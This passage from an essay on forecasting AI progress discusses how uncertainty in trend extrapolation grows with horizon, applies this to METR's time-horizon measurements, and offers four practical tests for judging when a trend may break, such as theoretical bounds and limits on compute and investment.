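| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | A factor of 1.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | A factor of 4 |
| 16 | 16 | 32 | 48 | A factor of 11 |

Extending the forecast from two periods to eight makes the variance 6.4 times as large and the typical error, in doublings, 2.5 times as large. Uncertainty about the drift accounts for a fifth of the variance at two periods, half when the forecast horizon equals the length of the record, and most of it at longer horizons.

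The forecaster also has to estimate the size of the shocks from these few observations, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 1.4 here. In Farmer and Lafond's data, errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They explain the difference by allowing shocks to persist, so that an unusually good year tends to precede another. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable, which is a reason for caution in forecasting AI.

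Using more past data reduced the errors in their study, at least up to 16 changes, which suggests that most technologies improved at a fairly steady rate. METR's time horizon, by contrast, has grown faster since 2024 than it did before. The rate estimated from the whole series is therefore out of date, but a forecaster who starts in 2024 has less than three years of data from which to estimate a more relevant one.

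The formula widens the range equally in both directions, so uncertainty about a trend is not evidence of a slowdown. A forecaster who expects a slowdown needs a separate argument for it.

### Four practical tests

Four questions can help a forecaster choose the probabilities in these calculations:

1. Does the theorem bound the quantity being forecast?
2. Does the theory predict the shape of the data?
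3. Is the forecast within the range that researchers have already measured?
4. Is an input such as data, money or power about to run out?

A theorem that directly bounds the quantity being forecast should override any trend. Suppose a company claims that 100,000 pass-or-fail verdicts will teach a model a directory of 10,000 random seven-digit telephone numbers. The directory contains about 232,500 bits and each verdict provides at most one, so the claim is false if the model has no other source for the numbers. This bound does not limit the time horizon, because no theorem converts bits into hours of human work. Each premise a forecaster adds to make that conversion lowers P(A).

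The shape of the data matters because a theory can be correct and still not change the forecast. For example, steady progress is evidence against a cost per verdict that keeps rising, but not against a constant inefficiency in RL. P(A) should be higher for a theory that predicted a pattern before anyone looked for it. LeCun's formula for compounding errors did badly on this test.

A forecast can go beyond the measured range in task length or type, as well as in date. METR's November 2026 results reach tasks of about a working week. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a month of work (about 167 hours) in mid-2027. That is only seven or eight months ahead, much shorter than the record itself, but the tasks would be about four times as long as the longest that models now complete half the time. A forecast about managing a company extends the trend to a type of work that no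 program can mark, and Nguyen's warning about closely related settings applies fully.

The inputs behind a trend matter because the trend itself doesn't show when one of them will stop growing. If a leading training run costs $5 billion and the cost grows 2.5-fold each year, a run five years later would cost nearly $490 billion, which few investors could finance. Wright's law is a better guide than Moore's in such a case because it ties progress to the input instead of time. Sarma and colleagues consider hardware costs and investment among the more informative inputs to AI forecasts, and they recommend monitoring that can detect a break in a trend as well as extend it.

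Measured growth rates give a rough estimate of the effect's size. Of the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Astral Codex Ten cites, about 3.6-fold came from more computation and threefold from better algorithms. If computation stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would go from 3.4 doublings a year to 1.6. If the time horizon kept pace with effective compute, its doubling time would rise from four months to almost nine. That is just enough to count as the slowdown in the worked example, so a forecaster who expects budgets to level off before 2029 should raise the 0.2, even without accepting any argument about RL. The effect would be larger if researchers need growing amounts of compute to discover better algorithms.
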